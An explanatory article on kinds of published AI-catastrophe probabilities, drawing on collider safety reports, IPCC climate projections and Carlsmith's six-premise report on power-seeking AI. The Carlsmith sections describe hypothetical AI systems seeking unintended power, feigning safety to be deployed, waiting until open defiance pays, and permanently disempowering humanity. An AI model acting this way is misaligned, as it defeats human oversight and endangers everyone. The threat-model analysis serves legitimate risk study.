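# Model-derived estimates of AI risk and their authors' all-things-considered credences

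## Three kinds of number that are called a probability of AI catastrophe

A probability of AI catastrophe is a figure, usually a percentage, for how likely it is that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or some other permanent loss on that scale. Researchers, forecasting groups and company executives have published many such figures, and journalists often quote them side by side under the nickname "p(doom)". There are three kinds, and one person can publish a different figure for each without contradiction. The first is calculated from an argument or simulation, using inputs the author chooses. The second is the author's own judgement of the evidence, which may be well above or below any figure the author has calculated. The third is the author's final belief after taking into account disagreement from other well-informed people.

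### Credences and the events they concern

The basic notion is credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. On one interpretation, that person should accept a price of $80 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. This is only a rough guide, because people who hate gambling may refuse the bet however confident they are, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Still, the betting interpretation gives meaning to a probability for something that can happen only once.

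The main alternative ties probability to how often something has happened. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 quantified claims about such hazards and contrasted the two notions. Researchers can count past asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions and work out a yearly rate. They have no recorded AI catastrophes to count, so figures for AI risk are credences, and anyone who publishes one should explain their reasons so that others can challenge them.

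A conditional credence is a person's credence in one claim, B, supposing that another claim, A, is true. The usual notation is P(B | A), read as "the probability of B given A". A person's credence that A and B are both true should equal P(A) multiplied by P(B | A).

The event also needs a definition. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction qualifies, and so might a world in which people survive but have permanently lost control to AI systems. Carlsmith thinks the second case is disputable enough to make it a separate step in his argument, with its own probability. Beard and colleagues use the term more loosely, for extinction, the collapse of civilisation and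 major catastrophes that people associate with either. Two authors who both give 5% may therefore mean different events or different deadlines. Carlsmith's figure covers only catastrophes before 2070 that come from AI systems seeking power.

Some forecasts give a date instead of a percentage, but each can be converted into the other. A forecaster's median year for an AI milestone is the year by which she thinks there is a 50% chance it will have arrived.

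### Model output

A model output is the number that follows from an explicit argument or simulation once somebody has chosen the inputs. The simplest method is premise decomposition, in which the author splits a claim into steps, gives each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplies the probabilities.

Suppose a researcher named Ruth wants to estimate the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. She multiplies the probabilities of three premises. She gives a 50% chance that developers will build AI systems that outperform people at most work that confers power. If they do, she gives a 40% chance that some of those systems will seek power that nobody meant them to have. If both happen, she gives a 30% chance that people will permanently lose control of their future. The model output is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%.

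The method was in use before it was applied to AI. Beard and colleagues describe it as a way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by treating the event as the end of a chain whose links are easier to estimate, then multiplying the conditional probabilities. One of their examples estimates the chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leads to nuclear war as the product of the probabilities of four events. Another estimates the risk that research on more transmissible influenza starts a pandemic, which requires a laboratory infection and then a failure of biosecurity. Two sets of researchers applied the same simple model to the influenza risk, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million because they used different inputs. Errors in the inputs carry through to a model's output, and correct arithmetic is no evidence that the inputs are right.

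Critics also suspect that splitting an argument into many premises tends to give probabilities that are too low, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith mentions one way this could happen. If people are generally reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, each extra premise lowers the product whether or not it adds a real obstacle. He also observes that using very few premises can hide steps that must all come true.

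For a simulation-based estimate, the modeller writes equations for how a process unfolds and gives each uncertain input a range of values. A computer then draws a value for every input and runs the process forward, repeating this thousands of times. This is called the Monte Carlo method. The share of runs in which an event occurs by a given year is the model's probability that it happens by then. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses this method to estimate when AI systems will be able to take over an AI company's coding work, and later all its research. The project says that only some of the inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

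Ruth could do the same with her three premises. Say she thinks the first is equally likely to deserve 30% or 70%, the second 20% or 60%, and the third 10% or 50%, and has a computer draw each value at random, independently of the others. Single runs range from 0.6% (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) to 21% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5), and the average over many runs is still 6%. The spread reflects her doubt about the inputs but not model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the argument or model is sound. Every run assumes that her three premises are the right ones and that she has combined them correctly.

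### From the model to an independent impression

An independent impression is what a person would believe after weighing the evidence and arguments, without giving any weight to the fact that other people disagree. An author has up to three kinds of thing to add to a model's output to reach an independent impression.

The first is any route to the event that the model leaves out. Ruth's 6% is her credence that all three premises come true, so it excludes catastrophes that happen when any of them is false. Carlsmith calls estimates from his own premises lower bounds for the same reason. He notes that people might deploy misaligned systems by accident, or build them out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive. Considering cases like these, Ruth puts the chance of a catastrophe in which at least one premise is false at 3%. The two possibilities are mutually exclusive, so she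 can add their probabilities to get 9%.

Ruth can put a number on a route she can name, but model uncertainty concerns mistakes she has not noticed, such as a confused concept, a premise that means something different from what she took it to mean, or a slip in the working. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) discuss the general problem in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on risk assessments for very unlikely disasters. A calculation gives the probability of the disaster assuming that the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may not be. They argue that allowing for this will nearly always raise a figure such as one in a billion, since almost any other answer is higher. A figure like 9% could move either way, depending on what Ruth would think if she learned that her argument was worthless. Suppose she would still say around one in eleven. Then her doubts, however serious, leave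 the number where it was.

The third addition is outside-view evidence, which is evidence from how similar predictions or events have turned out. *Inside vs. outside view*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, gives the example of a team designing a school curriculum. Someone taking the inside view estimates how long the job will take from the details of this team and curriculum, while someone taking the outside view starts from how long earlier teams needed for similar curricula. The contrast goes back to a 1993 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. For AI catastrophe, the difficulty is choosing the comparison. Ruth might lower her estimate because most past predictions of technological doom failed, or raise it because of what has happened to less capable species after more capable ones arrived. She decides that neither comparison is close enough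 to count for much and stays at 9%. Another author with the same model might have halved the figure at this point.

So 9% is Ruth's independent impression, though other people's arguments may have influenced it. If a colleague had shown her a safeguard she had overlooked, and she had lowered her third premise from 30% to 20% as a result, the model output would have dropped to 4% and the independent impression to 7%, assuming the other routes stayed at 3%. The 7% would still be her own judgement, because she would have changed her estimate in response to the colleague's reason, not the colleague's confidence.

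"Outside view" has a second meaning. According to the EA Forum entry, people also use the term for a view that takes into account the fact that other reasoners have reached different conclusions. A forecaster who reports that she lowered her number "on the outside view" may have looked up a historical frequency, or may only have noticed that most experts are less worried than she is. The first adjustment is justified to the extent that the past cases resemble the present one, and the second to the extent that the experts deserve trust. The entry also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the term. From here on, "outside view" means only evidence from similar past cases, and "deference" means taking other people's conclusions into account.

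### Deference and the all-things-considered credence

Deferring to other people means moving one's credence toward theirs because they hold it, not because of their reasons. The EA Forum wiki's *Independent impression* separates the two remaining kinds of number by deference, which an independent impression excludes and an all-things-considered belief allows for. The physician and writer Gregory Lewis made the same distinction in 2017, calling them "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

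An all-things-considered credence is a person's final belief after allowing for model uncertainty, evidence outside the model and deference to others' views. The person must also judge whom to defer to, who might be specialists in the subject or superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in scored forecasting tournaments.

A group of peers whose judgement Ruth respects as much as her own puts the risk at 3%. She has heard their arguments, and her own estimate is still 9%. She gives the two figures equal weight and averages them, so her all-things-considered credence is 6%.

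The example assumes that Ruth gives her peers' estimate the same weight as her own. Philosophers have argued for years over whether people should move toward the view of someone who disagrees with them but is equally able and informed. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) argues that they should, but reports that this position has been severely criticized and that one critic has declared there is no hope for it. Even people who accept the principle have to decide whether to count peers individually or as a group. Ruth counted hers as a single person. If there are five of them and she gives each the same weight as herself, the average becomes (9 + 5 × 3) ÷ 6, or 4%.

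Only the last of Ruth's figures is her credence. Her independent impression is what she would believe if she ignored what others think, which she does not. Betting shows why she cannot hold both figures as credences. With a credence of 9% in catastrophe, she would pay $9 for a bet that returns $100 if it happens. With a credence of 6%, she would pay $94 for a bet that returns $100 if it does not. If she made both bets, she would spend $103 and receive $100 whether or not the catastrophe happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a standard argument from it that a person's credences must obey the rules of probability.

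Ruth's final 6% matches the product of her premises only by coincidence, and the two figures respond differently to changes. A reader who thinks the first premise deserves 80% can put that into Ruth's argument and get 9.6%, and Carlsmith invites his own readers to make this sort of substitution. Nobody can do that with the all-things-considered figure, because it has no separate input for the first premise. If Ruth's peers moved to 9%, her final credence would rise to 9% too, but the model output would stay at 6%. If she learned that her second premise was false, the model output would fall to zero, but her final credence would not, since catastrophe could still happen in ways her premises don't cover.

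Published figures rarely fit just one of these kinds. Carlsmith writes that he tried, "hazily", to fold his outside-view doubts into the probabilities he gave his premises, and he based the probability of his first premise partly on expert opinion. His final figure has the form of a model output, but the probabilities he multiplied to get it already reflected some outside-view evidence and perhaps some deference. The AI Futures Project's forecasters publish their simulation's results next to what they call their all-things-considered views. They also argue that expert opinion on when advanced AI will arrive is too divided, and mostly not thought through enough, to replace one's own forecast. They describe adjusting the results chiefly for things the simulation leaves out and mistakes it may contain, so their final figures may involve far less deference than Ruth's does.

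## Collider safety reports and climate projections

Physicists and climate scientists had to deal with the gap between a model output and a credence before AI forecasters did. From 1999 on, critics asked whether new particle colliders could destroy the Earth, and the physicists who replied either calculated tiny probabilities or said there was no risk. Climate scientists run dozens of computer models, which give different estimates of how much the Earth will warm. Researchers in both fields have described ways to turn a calculated figure into one that a reader should believe.

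### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues work through the case of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the report's argument is sound. The scientists who wrote the report have estimated only P(X | A), and their reader needs P(X). The rules of probability connect the two:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

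The reader has to supply P(not A), the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X | not A), her credence in the catastrophe if it does. For an argument that looks very solid, Ord and colleagues put both at one in a thousand. The first term of the sum is then slightly under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

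The same applies when scientists call an event impossible. They set P(X | A) to zero, which does not change the second term of the sum.

Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can be certain that doing so won't destroy the world. When there is no plausible mechanism, they say, disaster is just as likely to follow from *not* dropping the pencil, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate is 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million. That is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

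### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish doubt about a model from doubt about the values of its parameters. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because it leaves out slips in the working and mistakes in the background theory. They divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. For someone estimating whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model applies that theory to particular bodies, and building it involves choices such as whether to ignore the pull of the other planets. The calculation works out what follows from the model. A theory or model need not be exactly true, only accurate enough for the question at hand, which Ord and colleagues call "adequate". If T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculation is correct, then:

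P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Experts have made mistakes in theories, models and calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactive decay, which generates more heat, and the true age is about 4.5 billion years. In 1954 the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

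Ord and colleagues use several kinds of records to estimate how common such mistakes are. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six papers per 100,000. The researchers who counted them estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so this is a lower bound on serious errors. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, got the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues conclude that one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a single simple calculation. Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and they accept that physicists may make fewer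 errors. But physicists would have to be enormously more reliable before a reader could take an estimate of one in a billion at face value.

### The collider reports

Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory might produce strangelets, clumps of a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and have not destroyed the Moon or stars. An analysis based on this argument, a key part of RHIC's safety report, put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

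In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to its inhabitants whether such disasters were rare or common. After correcting for this, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, a tighter upper bound than the original argument had given.

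Physicists had more trouble with black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how their case for safety changed. In 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that under certain assumptions black holes could form in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A CERN group reported in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process no experiment had confirmed. In 2004 one of the pioneers of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned an analysis that would not depend on evaporation alone.

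Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published that analysis in 2008. They argued that several physical theories imply that black holes would decay quickly. They added that a stable black hole could be dangerous when made in the collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which current physics suggests it could not do. Finally, they argued that even if it could, either the black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ord and colleagues commend this layered approach, because each argument covers the possibility that the previous one fails.

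Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC's safety report should not settle the question. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the second half of the formula must be less than 1.5 in ten million. If only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues say the numbers are only illustrative, but that nobody had given a substantive argument for a probability that low.

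The disagreement is therefore mostly about P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to measure. A defender of the LHC could say that physicists replaced each argument that failed and the conclusion held up every time, while a critic could say that they started from the conclusion and looked for arguments to support it. Johnson sees some evidence for the critic's view. All five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on a safety report, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". His reason was that the cosmic-ray argument always answers the latest speculation, so his remark fits the defender's view equally well.

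### The same formula at 5%

Probabilities of AI catastrophe are usually far larger than one in a billion, and the formula behaves differently at that size. It is easier to see how if the terms are rearranged:

P(X) = P(X | A) + P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)]

The correction is the chance that the argument is unsound multiplied by how much the reader's credence would change if it were. Suppose a researcher's argument gives a 5% probability of catastrophe, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is unsound. If she would then believe 20%, her overall probability is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20%, or 9.5%. If she would then believe 1%, it is 3.8%. If she would still believe 5%, it stays at 5%. For the same reason, Ruth could doubt her own argument and remain at 9%.

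| Output if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument fails | Credence if it fails | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in 1,000 | One in 1,000 | Just over one in a million |
| 5% | 30% | 20% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 3.8% |
| 5% | One in 1,000 | 20% | 5.015% |
| 90% | 30% | 10% | 66% |

The correction raises very low outputs, lowers very high ones, and can move middling ones either way. Adding the routes that Carlsmith left out of his premises, however, can only raise his figure.

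Ord and colleagues say that the correction hardly matters when the starting probability is moderate, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. That difference is one in 100,000, which equals a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw times a one in 100 chance of disaster given a flaw. In the 9.5% example, the product is 30% × 20%, or 6%, which is 6,000 times as large. The correction cannot exceed the chance that the argument fails, so it is at most a tenth of a percentage point if only one argument in a thousand is flawed. That may be a fair assumption for calculations based on well-tested physics. Arguments about AI catastrophe have no comparable theory behind them and use concepts that researchers still dispute. Nobody has measured how often such arguments fail, but 30% is not an extravagant guess.

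A reader who uses the formula must also decide what goes into P(X | not A). This is the credence she would have in X without the argument, so it draws on everything else she knows. The formula gives her independent impression if she leaves other people's opinions out of both numbers she supplies, and something closer to an all-things-considered credence if she gives those opinions weight.

### Model-land

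Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, discuss the same mistake in the use of computer simulations. "Model-land" is their name for a hypothetical world in which the model is exactly right, so that the share of runs with some outcome is the probability of that outcome. They argue that anyone who presents such a share as a real-world probability is implicitly judging the model's structure to be perfect. The real world also contains "Big Surprises", important events that the model cannot produce. Their example is economic models, popular with central banks, that had no financial sector, which may well have ruled out a banking collapse like that of 2007–08 in any run.

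Adding detail to a model may not improve its forecasts. In many complex systems, a small mistake in a model's equations can grow into a very large forecast error, so a more realistic model sometimes forecasts worse. Combining several models may not solve this problem, since it isn't clear why a collection of imperfect models should represent the range of possible futures.

Thompson and Smith describe two ways to decide how far to trust a model. For tasks like weather forecasting, people can compare hundreds of forecasts with what happened. For tasks like projecting the climate of 2100, people will have replaced the model long before the outcome is known, so experts have to judge how closely it matches reality and publish that judgement with the output. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe fall into the second group. Ord and colleagues suggest partly testing an argument in such cases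 by checking whether it also gives the right frequency for smaller, more common accidents.

### How the IPCC adjusts its models

Thompson and Smith use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as their example of good practice. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2013) defines "very likely" as a probability of 90–100% and "likely" as 66–100%. It also includes a table of projected warming for the end of the century. In the scenario with the highest emissions, the models' average was 3.7°C above the 1986–2005 level, and the 5th to 95th percentile range across models was 2.6°C to 4.8°C.

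That range covers the middle 90% of the models, so someone taking them at face value would call it "very likely". The IPCC called it only "likely", citing "additional uncertainties or different levels of confidence in models" in a note to the table. The temperature range stayed the same, but the probability of a result outside it rose from 10% to as much as 34%. Thompson and Smith read "likely" as about a two-thirds chance and call the change large, but 66% is the minimum under the IPCC's definition, so the change could be smaller. Readers also cannot tell from "likely" whether the extra probability lies above or below the range.

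The formula from the collider case also applies here. Even if warming were certain to fall outside the range whenever the models were inadequate, the chance that they are inadequate would have to be about 27% to raise the probability of warming outside the range from 10% to 34%. The IPCC gives no such figure, and the calculation uses the lowest value that "likely" allows. But it suggests that the IPCC's scientists were prepared to consider a chance of failure close to the 30% in the AI example, even though climate models rest on far better-tested science.

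The IPCC made other kinds of adjustment in the same summary. For warming in 2016–2035, it weighed several lines of evidence and gave a range of 0.3°C to 0.7°C, lower than the models' range. For sea level, it said that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the sea floor could push the rise well above its "likely" range. It had medium confidence that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre by 2100.

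By the next report, many of the models had changed. A model's sensitivity is how much the planet eventually warms in it after carbon dioxide doubles. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in the *Summary for Policymakers* of the 2021 report, drew on several lines of evidence to give a best estimate of 3°C and a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C. On average, the new models were more sensitive than this best estimate. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) puts the share above 5°C at 18%.

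In 2021 the IPCC therefore combined the models with outside evidence for the first time. According to Carbon Brief, it averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by how well they matched past warming, then combined them with the output of a simpler model that its scientists had tuned to the IPCC's own estimate of climate sensitivity. Depending on the scenario, the adjusted projections for 2100 are 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the models. For very high emissions, Allan and colleagues gave a "very likely" range of 3.3°C to 5.7°C above the 1850–1900 level, meaning a probability of at least 90%. In 2013 the IPCC had kept the models' range for the end of the century and reduced its confidence in it.

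The adjusted projections covered only a few global quantities, such as average temperature and sea level. Researchers studying local heatwaves or rainfall still had to use the models themselves, and many simply averaged them. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, warned against this. They argued that findings that climate change was "worse than we thought" often reflected the hottest models, though they also stressed that continued emissions would lead to dangerous warming. In earlier reports the IPCC had mostly counted every model equally. This worked reasonably well because the models' range matched the other evidence, which may be why so many researchers kept doing it after the two no longer matched.

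Hausfather and colleagues suggest leaving out models whose short-term response to carbon dioxide falls outside the IPCC's "likely" range. According to Carbon Brief, this method closely reproduces the IPCC's adjusted projections but discards about 40% of the models. Researchers can still use the discarded models that show high warming to study unlikely but severe outcomes.

Later comparisons with observed temperatures support the adjustment for global warming. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, which shares an author with the 2022 article, reports that the new models' average has warmed about 25% faster than the real world over the past 55 years. But Kornhuber (2024), in *Global emergence of regional heatwave hotspots outpaces climate model simulations*, found that extreme heat in some regions has increased faster than in the simulations. Scaling down every result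 to correct for the models that run too hot would make heatwave projections for those regions worse.

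## Joe Carlsmith's six premises and his overall probability

In his report on power-seeking AI, made public in April 2021, Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability from his own judgement. The probabilities multiply to about 5%. Climate scientists could compare their adjusted projections with later temperatures, but Carlsmith had no comparable record to check himself against. In May 2022 he added notes raising the estimate to more than 10% but left the six probabilities unchanged, so the report now contains both figures.

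### The six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what gaining power over people would let it do. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true, and the last column gives the product of the probabilities up to that row.

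| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
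| 5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith says little in the report about whether APS systems will be feasible. He based his 65% estimate on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy research and on expert opinion.

He put the probability of strong incentives to build APS systems at 80% because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many tasks that people want AI to do. Developers might also produce these traits as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the work without together forming an APS system. He was wary of his own intuition that certain tasks obviously need a planner.

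Carlsmith gave 40% to the third premise, that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power wrongly in the situations they meet than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power wrongly, whatever the situation, because developers select systems whose behaviour scores well and do not directly control or understand their objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers can restrict those situations and limit what the system can do. Training hard against visible power-seeking might also remove much of it. A dangerous system could look attractive to deploy by pretending to be safe, but he considered that a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be watching for. He expected ordinary tests to reveal many other problems, and the threat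 of regulation or lawsuits to deter companies.

If developers have tempting but dangerous systems, Carlsmith thought it 65% likely that some would cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected many companies and governments to make deployment decisions, some much less carefully than others, and he was pessimistic about international coordination. But he also expected a good number of smaller failures to serve as warnings first, and he thought everyone involved would have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale.

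Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that humans would permanently lose power if misaligned AI caused $1 trillion of damage. Serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans, and societies have held back from other technologies, such as human cloning. These responses might come too late if AI capabilities advanced very quickly. They might also fail if safe methods cost more than risky ones, or if misaligned systems behaved well for years until open defiance became worth the risk.

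Carlsmith had not thought much about the final premise, and gave it 95%. He was not convinced by the objection that all highly intelligent systems will come to share the same good objectives, so that a future under their control would go well. If programmers built an AI to lose at chess, he argued, making it more intelligent would not persuade it that it ought to win. He did not assume that humans should keep power forever, and thought sharing it with AI systems might be right if people chose to with full knowledge of what they were doing.

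### What the 5% covers

The 5% is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, since systems that do not meet the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith would have raised the figure to 6% or 7% to cover cases outside the premises, though he called this adjustment "especially unprincipled". The adjustment is small because he thought the premises captured his main uncertainties. If he learned that one of the premises was false, he would be far less worried, at least about the next half-century.

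Even 7% would not be his total probability of an AI catastrophe, because it leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people and those in which misaligned systems do the damage without seeking power. It also covers only the years to 2070. A later deadline would raise the figure, and so would assuming that developers build sufficiently advanced systems.

These omissions make the number too low as a measure of all AI risk, but Carlsmith also had two general doubts that lowered it. First, the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He accepted that people can forecast some things decades ahead, such as whether the climate will be hotter, but he suspected that visions of the future like this one usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. Second, he expected his thinking to be biased in ways that would be hard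 to correct, because most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it, and he had himself chosen to work on existential risk.

He called both of these "outside view" doubts. Only the doubt about specific visions of the future is an outside view in the sense used here, because it rests on how similar predictions have turned out. His doubt about his friends and colleagues concerns deference, because it is a reason not to give much weight to their agreement with him.

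Carlsmith made a rough allowance for both doubts when he chose the six probabilities. He did not say which premises he had lowered or by how much, so nobody can work out what the 5% would have been without that allowance. A reader who halves the 5% because speculative arguments usually fail may be counting the same doubt twice. A reader who substitutes her own probability for one premise still keeps whatever allowance he made in the other five.

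### How far the number moves

Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the premises, which gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%. He did not list the values, but six premises at 32% each would give about 0.1%, and six at 86% each would give about 40%. Two people could therefore disagree by a factor of 400 without either thinking that any premise was absurd or certain.

When he sampled values from ranges for the premises, the results spread a little less widely. He warned that this method misses some correlations. Ruth's three-premise argument from earlier shows how much correlations can matter. She thought each premise deserved either a high value (70%, 60%, 50%) or a low one (30%, 20%, 10%), and drawing these independently gave an average of 6%. If instead either all the high values are right or all the low ones are, with equal chances, the two possible products are 21% and 0.6%,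 which average 10.8%.

She can get the same answer by multiplying the premises' probabilities, but only if she updates them at each step. If the first premise is true, the high values become more likely, and her probability for the second should rise from 40% to 48%. If both are true, her probability for the third should rise from 30% to 45%. The product is then 0.5 × 0.48 × 0.45, or 10.8%. Carlsmith mentions the difficulty of imagining this kind of update as a possible bias in his method. When the premises support one another, using the probability each would have on its own makes the product too low.

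His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. He took this as another reason not to put much weight on the numbers, but thought people might reasonably worry more about the true risk being higher.

### The argument in three premises

The number of premises can affect the answer, as in the multiple-stage fallacy, so Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises in an appendix. The probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 stays at 65%. He lowered the probability that safe systems will be much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones from 40% to 35%, because this version does not assume strong incentives to build APS systems, and without them fewer dangerous systems would look worth deploying. He gave 20% to the third premise, that deployed systems will disempower people on a scale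 that amounts to an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.55%, which he rounded to 5%.

The shorter version should give a higher probability than the longer one, because any catastrophe that fits all six premises also fits the three, and the three also allow for catastrophes without strong incentives. But the shorter version gives 4.55% and the longer one 5.1%. The difference is tiny compared with the changes in his central estimate, and he seems to have chosen every probability in steps of five points. Raising the shorter version's last premise from 20% to 25% would give 5.7%.

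He also rewrote both versions in positive form, as a series of ways in which things could go well. In the shorter one, there is a 35% chance that APS systems will not be feasible by 2070. If they are, there is a 65% chance that safe ones will not be much harder to build. If they are much harder, there is still an 80% chance that dangerous systems will not disempower people on a catastrophic scale. People avoid this kind of catastrophe if any one of these turns out true:

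0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) ≈ 95%

Each positive probability is 100% minus its negative counterpart, so the two forms had to agree. Carlsmith used the positive form to check whether the numbers still seemed right when the question was about safety. He found this somewhat helpful, but he was so used to the six premises that he doubted it reduced bias much. He had also deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions, so the fact that all of them give about 5% is weak support for that figure.

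### The revision of May 2022

In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith wrote that his probability estimates had shifted since April 2021 and that he now put the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. He did not give new probabilities for the premises.

In 2021 Carlsmith presented the 5% as his own "highly-unstable, subjective estimate", which already took his outside-view doubts into account. Some later summaries instead treat it as the model's output and "more than 10%" as the all-things-considered view he held at the same time, with the difference reflecting everything he thought the model left out. But he had said he would add only a point or two for catastrophes outside the premises, which does not reach 10%. The notes describe a change of mind over about a year. They do not mention other people's opinions, so there is no sign that deference played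 a part.

To get above 10%, Carlsmith must have raised his probability for at least one later premise or put more weight on catastrophes outside the six premises. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would arrive by 2070, the product would have been only 7.9% with the other five probabilities unchanged.

In his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he explained that fairly soon after releasing the report, he had noticed that his 5% overall estimate did not fit with his 65% for the first premise. Together, they implied about 92% confidence that people would come through safely if developers built APS systems. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than 92% confidence would suggest.

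The argument relies on the rule that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose Carlsmith expected to put the risk at 20% once APS systems were feasible. With a 65% chance of reaching that point, his credence now should be at least 0.65 × 20%, or 13%, even if he would think the risk was zero otherwise. The rule also limits how often large increases should happen. Someone at 5% should think there is at most an even chance of ever reaching 10%, because a greater chance would put her average above 5%.

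After more than doubling his estimate, Carlsmith asked whether he had seen enough alarming evidence in the meantime to justify the increase. He answered "maybe", then offered the simpler explanation that he had been wrong. For years the arguments had persuaded him intellectually without making him afraid, and he had taken his lack of fear as a reason for scepticism, though he later trusted it less. He had expected language models to improve quickly but was still surprised when he used the latest ones, and he concluded that his instincts had not reflected things he already knew.

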